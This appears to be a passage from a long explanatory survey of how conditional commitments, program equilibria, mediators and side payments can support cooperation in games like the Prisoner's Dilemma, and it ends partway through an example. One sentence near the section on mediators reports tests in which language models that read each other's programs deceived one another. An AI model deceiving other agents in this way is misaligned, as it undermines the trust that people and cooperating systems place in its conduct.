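The procedure builds on a model without messages that Rosenschein developed with two colleagues in Stanford reports from 1984. Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein (1986), in *Cooperation Without Communication*, asked what agents can achieve by reasoning about each other's moves. Sometimes an agent needs to know almost nothing about the others. If one action gives it a payoff of 2 or 3 and another gives it 0 or 1, it can rule out the second even if the other agent is malicious or acts at random.

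But silent reasoning can fail even when agents want the same thing. Suppose both get 7 if they choose A, 6 if they choose B, and 4 or 5 if they choose differently. An agent that expects the other to choose B should choose B too. The silent model leads both agents to choose A only with a further assumption, such as that each expects the other to respond rationally to whatever it does. The Prisoner's Dilemma required still more assumptions. Genesereth and colleagues also saw advantages in applying rationality to whole decision procedures instead of individual actions, much as some decision theorists evaluate the stranded hitchhiker's policy.

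With offers, the agents in this example can agree on the outcome worth 7 by each proposing it. Offers also work when several plans are equally good, a case the silent model could not solve. For example, two robots may need to do different jobs without caring who does which. Each can offer both arrangements, and the arbiter picks one. No agent would want to break either of these deals, so enforcement is unnecessary and the benefit comes from communication. Agents could also do without an arbiter if they exchanged names and followed a shared rule, such as giving the first job to whoever's name comes first.

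### From single offers to negotiation

The 1985 procedure allows only one round of offers. The journal version, *Single-phase agreements among rational agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1993), describes it as a "one-phase" mechanism. By then, Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin were also designing negotiations with several rounds.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, describe the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, two agents propose deals at the same time, and neither may demand more than it did before. They agree when one agent's proposal gives the other agent more than that agent is asking for. If both proposals do this, a coin toss decides between them. If neither agent concedes in a round, the negotiation ends and each gets what it would have had without an agreement.

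When offers bind only if matched, an agent can start with a high demand and lower it after seeing the other agent's, which isn't possible with a single offer. The agent still needs a strategy for deciding when to concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the agent less willing to risk a breakdown should concede next. Harsanyi showed that two players who follow this rule reach the deal that maximises the product of their gains, which is Nash's bargaining solution.

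Zlotkin and Rosenschein also treat multiple equilibria differently in the 1996 paper. They imagine companies meeting to agree on rules for their automated agents before building them. One good equilibrium is then enough, even if there are bad ones, because the designers can publicly choose the strategy that leads to it. This largely answers the objection to step 5 of the Prisoner's Dilemma argument. If the designers agree that their agents will accept 3 or more, none of them gains by secretly building an agent that holds out for 5. Choosing a strategy publicly helps less in Chicken, where each designer would prefer an equilibrium in which the other's agent yields. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also still assume that someone outside the negotiation enforces the deal.

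Enforcing a deal does not stop an agent from lying beforehand about what it needs. Suppose two postmen share a circular route 8 km long that starts and ends at the post office. The first has a letter for a house 1 km away in one direction and another for a house 3 km away in the opposite direction. The second has a letter for a house on the far side of the circle, 4 km away. Working alone, each would have to walk 8 km, but either could deliver all three letters in a single lap. If they toss a coin to decide who goes, each walks 4 km on average.

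Suppose the first postman hides the letter for the nearby house. He appears to need only 6 km for his own work, so he can refuse to walk the whole lap. If the two can only divide up the letters, the second postman ends up with all the declared letters and walks 8 km, no further than he would have alone. The first secretly delivers the hidden letter in 2 km.

A different kind of deal removes this advantage. The agents use a lottery to decide which postman delivers all the declared letters, and they choose the odds that maximise the product of their apparent gains. The liar then has a 3/8 chance of walking the lap and a 5/8 chance of walking 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. He therefore expects to walk 4.25 km, slightly more than if he had told the truth.

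Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that no lie is profitable under such all-or-nothing deals if the tasks are "concave", meaning that an extra set of tasks never adds more work to a whole workload than to part of it. Sending faxes meets this condition when the only work is connecting to each destination. Delivering letters generally doesn't, because a house on the way during a short trip may require a detour during a longer one. A postman can therefore sometimes gain by claiming to have an extra letter, and he can write one on the spot if the deal requires him to hand it over.

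## How much cooperation can conditional commitments support?

In principle, conditional commitments can support full cooperation in any two-player game whose payoffs both players know. The matched offers of Rosenschein and Genesereth achieve this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they require an arbiter to compare the offers and announce a deal. With conditional commitments, each player's own device can do the checking, but it is hard to write conditions that always determine what happens.

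### Circular commitments

Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) point out in *A commitment folk theorem* that no pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma if Row commits to doing whatever Column does and Column commits to doing the opposite of what Row does, because no outcome satisfies both commitments. If both commit to matching each other, as in the first section, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both commitments.

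Nigel Howard proposed the first repair in 1971, in his theory of metagames. At the lowest level, a player chooses an action. One level up, a player chooses a rule for responding to the other's action, and one level above that, a rule for responding to the other's rule. Each rule refers only to the level below it, so the rules can't be circular. Kalai and colleagues suspect that the theory found few applications because this hierarchy is so complex.

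A simpler repair is to add a default outcome. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021), players submit rules for responding to each other's actions. If no outcome fits all the rules, or if several do and none of them is best for everybody, all players get the worst payoff in the game. When two players each submit a rule to match the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the rules, and the players cooperate because both prefer that outcome.

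Conditional commitments work well for two players, but with four or more, the rules can support any outcome, even one that gives a player less than their secured payoff. The players can choose rules such that if any one of them departs from their rule, no outcome satisfies all the rules and everybody gets the worst payoff. A player therefore can't safely ignore the others' rules and just choose an action.

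### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by having each device respond to the other player's device rather than to the action that device produces. In the shop example, each advertisement states a price and a rule for responding to the price printed in the other. If both shops print $500 and promise to undercut any printed price by $50, both sell at $450.

Formally, each player *i* has a set of actions *S*ᵢ and a set of devices *D*ᵢ. A response function

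*R*: *D*₁ × *D*₂ → *S*₁ × *S*₂

assigns one pair of actions to every pair of devices. The two sets of devices and the response function together make up a device space. The players choose their devices simultaneously, and the devices then choose the actions. This is an ordinary game with devices in place of actions, so it has Nash equilibria in the usual sense.

Players may not want to commit. A device space is voluntary if each player has a neutral device for each of their actions. A neutral device plays its action whatever the other player's device is, and the other player's device responds the same way to all of a player's neutral devices. Choosing a neutral device therefore amounts to privately choosing an action in the original game.

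Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce settlement. Each spouse can hire a lawyer or appear in person. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everyone else, and all the lawyers know each other's types. With Row and Column as the spouses and the payoffs of the running example, the game looks like this:

| | Column hires a flexible lawyer | Column hires a tough lawyer | Column cooperates in person | Column defects in person |
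|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row hires a flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row hires a tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Row cooperates in person** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects in person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. Neither wants to change, because the other's lawyer would defect against a spouse who switched to a tough lawyer or defected in person, and that spouse would get 1.

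It is also an equilibrium for both to hire tough lawyers and get 1 each. But this equilibrium is fragile. A flexible lawyer does as well as a tough one in three of the four columns and gains 2 in the other, so Row should hire a flexible lawyer if there is any chance that Column will.

A flexible lawyer defects even against an unrepresented spouse who cooperates, because the lawyer can't see what an unrepresented spouse is going to do. A lawyer who cooperated with any unrepresented spouse would have to cooperate with all of them, and they would then do better to defect.

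### The commitment folk theorem

A folk theorem is a result that every feasible outcome giving each player at least their secured payoff can be an equilibrium. An outcome is feasible if some lottery over the game's possible results produces it on average. The best-known folk theorems are about games repeated indefinitely, but Kalai and colleagues prove one for games played once. They show that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a single voluntary device space has equilibria that produce all of these outcomes.

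In the Prisoner's Dilemma, conditional commitments can support payoffs of 3 each, but also 1 each and some very lopsided payoffs. For example, there could be a 1/3 chance that both players cooperate and a 2/3 chance that only Row defects. Row would then expect 4.33 and Column 1, which is no more than Column could have secured without any commitment.

The lawyers only had to support one pair of actions. To see why the general proof needs more than that, consider this game, which Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish:

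| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting is dominant, and each player's secured payoff is 2. No pair of actions gives both players more than 2. If they could take turns relinquishing, they would average 5 each, but they play only once, so they need a coin toss that neither can rig to decide who relinquishes.

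In the proof, each device has three parts:

- a plan, which lists the possible outcomes and gives each a probability
- a number between 0 and 1
- a fallback action

If both devices name the same plan, they add their numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to pick an outcome from the plan. If the plans differ, each device plays its fallback. A player who doesn't want to commit can leave the plan blank and play the fallback.

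Suppose both players name the plan in which each is equally likely to be the one who fights, with Row fighting if the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is below 0.5. If Row's number is 0.7 and Column's is 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the fractional part is 0.3, so Row fights and Column relinquishes. This is a jointly controlled lottery. If either player picks a number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so the other can't gain by choosing cleverly. The players therefore don't need an outsider to toss a coin.

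Each player also chooses a fallback, which in this game is fighting, that limits the other to the secured payoff. A player who names a different plan therefore gets at most 2 instead of an expected 5. In some games, such as matching pennies, a fallback works only if the other player can't predict it. Players then pick it at random when they choose their devices, and the device space excludes any device that could read the other's fallback and exploit it.

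The devices resemble the matched offers of the previous section, which also came with a fallback. Kalai and colleagues describe how a contract could also include the lottery. Suppose two parents both want custody of a child. Each signs the contract and encloses the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, one parent gets custody, and if they don't, the other does. Instead of using envelopes, each parent could openly submit a very large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, nobody else could tell which it was until the parent revealed the factors.

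Players still have to settle on the same plan out of infinitely many, so the theorem does not predict that they will cooperate. Cheap talk can help them agree on a plan, although it can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by itself. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, each of which takes effect only if both sign it. The two are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking first.

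A different procedure can rule out the bad equilibria in some games. In *Commitment Design* (Xiong, 2018), players announce commitments one after another and then vote on the whole set, which binds them only if everyone accepts. If anyone objects, the players try again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Xiong proves that with enough rounds, every subgame perfect equilibrium is efficient in games where players move in turn and see all earlier moves, and where one player is indifferent between two outcomes only if all players are. If Row moves first in the running example, one round is enough. Row offers to cooperate, and Column offers the same because Row would veto anything less.

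### More than two players

Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to more players in the same way. If one player departs from the plan, the other players' devices run a joint lottery to decide how to punish that player.

This coordination can make a punishment harsher. Suppose a player calls heads or tails and gets 1 unless two opponents both choose the opposite side. If the opponents toss separate coins, they both choose the opposite side a quarter of the time, so the player expects 0.75. If they share one coin, they do so half the time, and the player expects 0.5. The secured payoff is lower when opponents can coordinate, so the theorem covers more outcomes, including some worse for the player being punished.

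### Programs that read each other

A computer program can serve as a commitment device because other programs can read it. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) credits this idea to John von Neumann, who explained that a program is both a set of instructions and a file. In Tennenholtz's model, each player submits a program that can read all the submitted programs before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

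For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz uses a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the program defects against that player, who then gets at most 1. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described such programs in the 1980s. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept.

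A game in which players submit programs that read each other's text is a special case of a device game. Each program responds to the other's text rather than its output, which avoids circularity. The game isn't voluntary in the sense defined above, though, because a program can read whether it faces "always cooperate" or "always defect", so players can't keep an unconditional choice private.

Tennenholtz's programs also support fewer outcomes than the devices of Kalai and colleagues. The programs can choose actions at random, but only independently of one another. In fight-or-relinquish, the highest equal payoff they can achieve is 3.125 per player, with each fighting with probability 5/8, whereas a joint lottery could give each player 5. Within this limit, Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for any number of players. Each program compares every other program's text with its own, and if one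 player's program differs, the others punish that player.

Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves are brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of the programs is enough to make them defect against each other, even though comments don't affect what a program does. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to think of them all in advance.

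**Proof-based programs** base their choice on what the other program will do instead of how it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. Like two players who have promised to match each other, they could consistently both cooperate or both defect. But Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem concerns formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument is as follows:

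1. Suppose there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate. Each would find it and cooperate.
2. So the system can prove that if mutual cooperation is provable, it will happen.
3. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove that both will cooperate.
4. Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.

FairBot can cooperate with versions of itself in other programming languages, and no opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system is sound. But it also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, getting a payoff of 3 when it could have defected and got 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

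A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch showed that FairBot still cooperates with itself if it considers only proofs up to a certain length, such as a million characters. A bigger obstacle is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent that is a large neural network.

**Simulation-based programs** avoid that difficulty by running the opponent's program. If two programs simply simulate each other, they never finish, because each simulation starts another. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one of them cooperates immediately, after 1/ε runs on average. Every program in the chain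 then copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

The price is that an opponent who always defects gets 5 with probability ε. At ε = 0.05, this gives the defector 1.2 on average, still much less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. A larger ε makes the program exploitable. If an opponent cooperates with probability *q*, the program cooperates with probability *p* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the opponent expects

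1 + 4*p* − *q* − *pq*.

Always defecting earns more than always cooperating only if ε is above 1/2, but occasional defection does so once ε is above 1/3. For example, at ε = 0.4, an opponent who defects 10% of the time expects a payoff of 3.014.

These repairs are more useful because some of the programs also cooperate with programs of a different kind. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that FairBot and the simulation-based program cooperate with each other. FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the other program will too, so facing that program is like facing a copy of itself. With a small change, PrudentBot also cooperates with the simulation-based program. PrudentBot has to accept a proof that its opponent *probably* defects against an unconditional defector, since the simulation-based program sometimes cooperates with anyone.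 None of these programs gets cooperation from the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If every program simulates the two others, each run starts up to two more, and the number of simulations can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that determines how many rounds they all simulate. A simulated program can't tell that it isn't making the real decision. These programs can support every feasible outcome that gives each player more than their secured payoff, but only with the shared randomness.

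To show why, Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one defects, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. A lawyer can enforce a split of 9 each, but only if two pirates hire one. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. Without shared randomness, the other two programs run separate simulations, so sometimes only one detects the defection and hires a lawyer, and the defector still gets 14. Even if each of them hires a lawyer 3/4 of the time, the first pirate expects 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating. With shared randomness, the other two can detect the defection together and both hire a lawyer, leaving the defector with 9.

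All of these programs require players to let others inspect or run their code, which Zhu and colleagues note may be impractical. Reading code can also help an agent take advantage of others. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites tests in which language models that could read each other's programs both cooperated and deceived.

### Mediators

A mediator offers to act for the players in a game. It acts for those who accept, but can't stop the others from playing for themselves. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea, and *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) defines it formally. For each group of players who might delegate to it, the mediator has a fixed strategy for choosing the whole group's actions, possibly by a joint lottery. In the simplest version, players tell the mediator only that they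 want to delegate.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both and each gets 3. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player, who gets 5 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, the same as by defecting in person. These are the same payoffs as with flexible lawyers, so delegating is never worse than defecting, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium. But the mediator needs only a record of who has delegated, whereas the lawyers had to recognise each other's types.

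A mediator can also run the lottery that independent programs can't. In Chicken, it can toss a coin to decide which driver yields, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 3.5, the same as the package offers in the previous section. If only one driver delegates, the mediator holds firm for that driver, so the other can get at most 2. Both drivers therefore have good reason to delegate.

Ivanov and colleagues report Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that in every symmetric game, some mediator can maximise the players' total payoff while making it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In an asymmetric game, the highest total may leave one player with less than their secured payoff, and that player will refuse to delegate. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by trial and error alongside the agents it served. When they trained it only to maximise the total, agents also sometimes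 refused to delegate, so they added constraints that made delegating worthwhile for each agent.

Even in a Nash equilibrium, two or more players might gain by deviating together. Monderer and Tennenholtz mainly looked for mediators that could make an agreement stable against groups as well as individuals. This stricter stability matters when there are many players who can talk to one another.

### When players have private information

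The results so far assume that everyone knows the payoffs. If players have private information, their choice of device can communicate it. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure that is equally likely to be in one of three places. Each of two players lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there. They can't talk, and they must arrive at the right place together to dig up the treasure. Without devices, they can succeed at most two-thirds of the time.

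Each player now has two devices to choose from. The "stubborn" device sends its owner home. The "flexible" device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device when the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

These players have no reason to mislead each other, but often players do. In *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), Françoise Forges considers players who make conditional commitments after learning their own private information. The payoffs they can reach in equilibrium are those that meet three conditions:

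- They are feasible.
- They are interim individually rational. Each player, knowing only their own information, expects at least as much as the others could hold them to.
- They are incentive compatible. No player would gain if the others treated them as having different information.

The last condition limits cooperation because an agreement can depend on what a player knows only if that player has no reason to lie about it. The postman in the previous section hid a letter to get a better deal, exploiting an agreement that didn't meet this condition.

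In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), devices can also disclose their owners' private information, conditional on the other players' devices. The disclosure must be verifiable, so players can withhold information but not fake it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that every feasible, interim individually rational outcome, including every efficient one, can then be an equilibrium, even if it isn't incentive compatible.

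Their main example is two countries on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. Country 1 proposes a division, and if Country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2's army may be strong or weak, and only Country 2 knows which. Suppose a strong army wins with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, and Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong.

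A strong Country 2 expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 can offer 0.6, which either type would accept, or 0.2, which only a weak one would accept. The higher offer leaves Country 1 with 0.4. The lower offer gives it 0.8 if Country 2 is weak and leads to a war worth 0.2 to Country 1 if Country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.44. So Country 1 makes the lower offer, and they fight if Country 2 is strong.

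Country 2 could avoid this by letting inspectors verify its strength. But if the inspectors also discovered a weak point in its defences, Country 1 would offer 0.6, which is just what a strong Country 2 expects from war, and also make a sneak attack on the weak point. A strong Country 2 therefore does better to keep the inspectors out and fight.

Conditional disclosure solves the problem. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if Country 1's device is committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering Country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. The payoffs without disclosure and with conditional disclosure are:

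| | No disclosure | Conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2, if strong | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Country 2, if weak | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Country 1, on average | 0.44 | 0.46 |

This agreement isn't incentive compatible, because a weak Country 2 would like Country 1 to treat it as strong and give it 0.7. Ordinary conditional commitments therefore couldn't support the agreement. It works here because Country 1 doesn't have to rely on Country 2's claims.

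Conditional disclosure is unnecessary if Country 2 can reveal its strength without revealing its weak point. A strong Country 2 would then have no reason to hide its strength, so Country 1 could conclude that a country that revealed nothing was weak, and would make the right offer either way. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect the harder case, where the two can't be revealed separately, to arise between AI systems, since a system might be able to prove something about itself only by sharing all of its source code, including parts that others could exploit.

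In their proof, each device discloses its owner's information only to players who have chosen the agreed devices. If one player chooses something else, the others still share information among themselves and use it to punish that player, who learns nothing. Like the program that requires an exact copy, these devices don't cooperate with a different device, even if it would behave the same way.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also adapt Oesterheld's simulation-based program. Their version usually checks what the other programs would disclose and do before disclosing anything, but with a small probability it discloses and cooperates unconditionally. The programs share a source of randomness, so copies of the program do this at the same time and always carry out the agreement. A dishonest player can still occasionally get information or cooperation without giving anything in return, so the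 programs form only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player might gain slightly by departing from the agreement.

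## Can promises of payment make cooperation rational?

Commitments about actions can only select among the payoffs a game already offers. Suppose Row can do Column a favour that costs Row 1 and is worth 10 to Column, and nothing Column can do in the game would benefit Row. Row will refuse to do the favour, whatever action Column commits to. But if Column is bound to pay 5 for the favour, both gain. Tewolde and colleagues use a game like this to show that payments can give players payoffs that their actions alone could not.

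A side payment is a transfer of payoff between players that is promised in advance and depends on what they play. Economists associate the idea with Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people whose actions affect each other will reach an efficient result by contract if their rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

The running Prisoner's Dilemma example looks like an easy case. Suppose each player is bound to pay the other 2.1 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out.

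| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| **Row defects** | 2.9, 2.1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both players. Any payment above 2 has this effect, just as any penalty *k* above 2 did in the first section. But this assumes that somebody else has chosen the players' promises. If Row and Column choose their own, Row can do better than 3.

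### Promising to pay for being allowed to defect

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied games in which players simultaneously make binding offers of side payments and then choose their actions. They found that the outcome can be inefficient even when contracts cost nothing to write and everybody knows the payoffs.

To see why, suppose Column makes the promise above, but Row replaces its own promise with two others. Row promises to pay 1.1 to Column if Row defects and Column cooperates, and to pay 2 to Column whenever Row cooperates.

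| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3.1, 2.9 | 0.1, 4.9 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is now dominant for Row, and Column's best reply is to cooperate, which earns it 1.1 instead of 1. Row gets 3.9, and can get as close to 4 as it likes by shrinking the bribe towards 1.

In the second promise, Row fines itself for cooperating. Row never has to pay this fine, but it removes the temptation to cooperate to collect Column's 2.1. Without it, Column would foresee that temptation and defect, and Row would end up with 2.1.

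Under Jackson and Wilkie's condition for two players, an outcome survives only if each player gets at least their solo payoff, which is what they could get by making promises while the other promises nothing. This is because a player who knows the other's promises can cancel them by promising to hand the money back, and can then add whatever promises would work best if the other had made none.

In the running game, Row's solo payoff is 4, because Row can defect, pay Column just over 1 to cooperate anyway, and keep the rest of the 5. Column's solo payoff is also 4, so the two players need 8 between them, but no outcome is worth more than 6 in total. So no pair of promises is an equilibrium unless the players randomise over what they promise. As Tewolde and colleagues report, unilateral promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

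The Stag Hunt of the first section passes the same test. Row can promise 3.1 to a partner who hunts stag while Row hunts hare. Hunting stag is then dominant for Column, so Row hunts stag too and pays nothing. Each hunter's solo payoff is 4, the same as they get from catching the stag together. An outsider could make the same promise to both hunters and also pay nothing. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied promises of this kind, which turn an existing equilibrium into dominant strategies. An outsider who wanted cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have to pay each player at least 2, because mutual cooperation isn't already an equilibrium.

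Side payments can even spoil a game that has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, give a lopsided version of Chicken:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

In this game of Chicken, the highest total payoff is 3, when only Row swerves, and that outcome is an equilibrium. But Row can promise to pay Column 20 only if that happens. Going straight is then dominant for Row, so Column swerves. Row gets 2 instead of 1, and the total falls to 2. Row's promise is really a threat, and because it works, Row never has to pay.

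Jackson and Wilkie found that promises can support every efficient outcome when there are three or more players. A player who deviates can cheaply cancel the payments the others have promised them, but not the payments the others have promised each other. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, points out that this result assumes players can promise more than they have and nobody can turn a payment down.

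### Contracts that need everyone's consent

Yamada shows that letting players refuse payments isn't enough to solve the problem. It makes Row's deviation simpler, because Row can refuse Column's 2.1 instead of fining itself for cooperating. Column can't stop Row by refusing the bribe in advance. The original deal deterred Row from defecting by making Row pay Column if it defected, so Column has to accept payment in that case.

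Promises of payment can make cooperation rational if they depend on each other. In Yamada's interdependent contracts, each player's promise lapses unless everybody accepts every payment, and players decide in advance which sets of promises they will accept. In the running game, Row and Column could each promise to pay the other 2 after defecting against a cooperator, and each accept the other's payments only if the other has made exactly the same promise. A lone defector then ends up with 3, no more than by cooperating. If Row promises 1.1 instead, Column rejects it, all the promises lapse, and both players defect and get 1 each.

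Yamada proves that such contracts can support any efficient outcome, for any number of players, as long as each player gets at least what they would in some equilibrium of the original game. They also work if nobody can promise more than the game pays them, provided that no player's agreed payoff is negative. With two players, it is enough for acceptance to depend on the promises, even if the promises don't depend on acceptance.

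Column's rule has to be binding, because once Row has offered 1.1, Column would rather accept it than reject it and get 1. Yamada's players can't reconsider, because they announce their acceptance rules at the same time as their promises.

Geffner and colleagues consider a version in which players vote after seeing the promises. If anyone votes against them, all the promises are void. Suppose the promises on the table would lead to mutual cooperation. The vote is then a small game of its own:

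| | Column accepts | Column rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Row rejects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both players accepting is an equilibrium. Both rejecting is also an equilibrium, though it looks as fragile as the one with two tough lawyers in the previous section.

But the argument for honest promises relies on it. Geffner and colleagues show that a vote can support every division of the largest total that leaves everyone better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. To deter Row from offering 1.1, both players must vote against the promises if Row makes that offer, even though accepting would give them 3.9 and 1.1 instead of 1 each. Both votes are rational if each player is certain that the other will reject. If either has any doubt, that player should accept, and Row's trick works again. A vote therefore protects Column less well than a refusal fixed in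 advance.

Geffner and colleagues have a different complaint about the vote, which is that players can rarely annul each other's binding contracts.

### Paying in small steps

Their alternative limits how much a player can promise at once. In each round, every player may add a small amount, up to a cap, to what they will pay in each outcome. The new promises are binding and public. The players then vote on whether to continue. A single vote to stop ends the negotiation, and they play the game with all the promises made so far.

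This game from their paper shows what the cap does:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **Row plays B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

Column does better with A whatever Row does, so both play A and get nothing. If both played B, they would get a total of 7. If Row paid Column 6 to play B, Row would end up with 4 and Column with 3.

With no cap, Row can do better by promising Column 3 whenever Row plays A, and only 1.1 if both play B. Row then prefers B whatever Column does, and Column's best reply is B, which gives it −1.9 instead of −2. Row gets 8.9, and Column is worse off than it would be without side payments.

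When each promise is capped at 1, Row promises Column one more unit in each of six rounds, and then they both play B. If Row ever holds back or promises something else, Column stops the negotiation and both play A. Row can't remove that threat in one round, because when Column plays A, Row gets 2 more from A than from B, and a promise of 1 is too small to reverse this.

Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff instead of handing it over, and in the running example this is enough to make cooperation rational. If each promise is capped at 0.5, each player promises in every round to destroy another 0.5 if they defect against a cooperator. After five rounds, a lone defector gets only 2.5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If either player deviates from this plan before then, both stop making promises and defect.

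This simple plan works only if the money is destroyed. If the defector paid the victim, after three rounds the victim would get 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player would then rather cooperate with a defector than defect too, so the plan would lose the threat it depends on. When the money is destroyed, mutual defection stays an equilibrium throughout, and the players end up in a Stag Hunt, as they did under the excuse clause in the first section.

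Geffner and colleagues prove two general results for games with finitely many players and actions. With transfers, small steps can support any division of the largest possible total payoff in which everyone gets more than in a given equilibrium of the original game. With destruction alone, small steps can support any outcome that is better for everyone than that equilibrium, and nobody destroys anything if everyone follows the plan.

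The result for transfers requires the original equilibrium to be "non-degenerate", which in practice means that it survives small changes to the payoffs. The counterexample has an equilibrium worth 5 to each player, in which the first player would do just as well with another action. By promising to destroy a tiny amount in that equilibrium, the first player makes the other action dominant and gets at least 9, while the second player gets 2. The efficient outcome is worth 12 in total, so giving the first player as much from it would leave the second with at most 3, less than the original 5.

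Halving the cap roughly doubles the bound on the number of rounds. Geffner and colleagues give no practical estimate of how small the cap must be in an arbitrary game, and their method requires everyone to know the payoffs. They compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up a few weapons at a time because giving up many at once would invite an attack.

Nothing forces the players to make progress in the negotiation. They can end it after the first round and defect, and a player who ends it to punish a small deviation loses as much as the deviator does. Geffner and colleagues reply that any bad equilibrium must stay close to an equilibrium of the original game, since each player can end the negotiation before the promises have changed much. That limits the harm from negotiating, but it leaves open whether two players would really abandon an agreement worth 3 each over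 a small deviation they could easily forgive.

### Contracts between learning agents

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) brought side payments to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues give the fuller account in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). Their agents play a Markov game, which moves through a series of states, each depending on the previous state and the agents' actions. Before the game starts, the agents can agree to binding transfers of reward under stated conditions.

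In the running game with two agents, Row proposes a contract and Column accepts or rejects it. If Column rejects it, they play the original game and get 1 each. Suppose Row proposes that anyone who defects pays the other 4.5, and that Column pays Row 1.9 if both cooperate.

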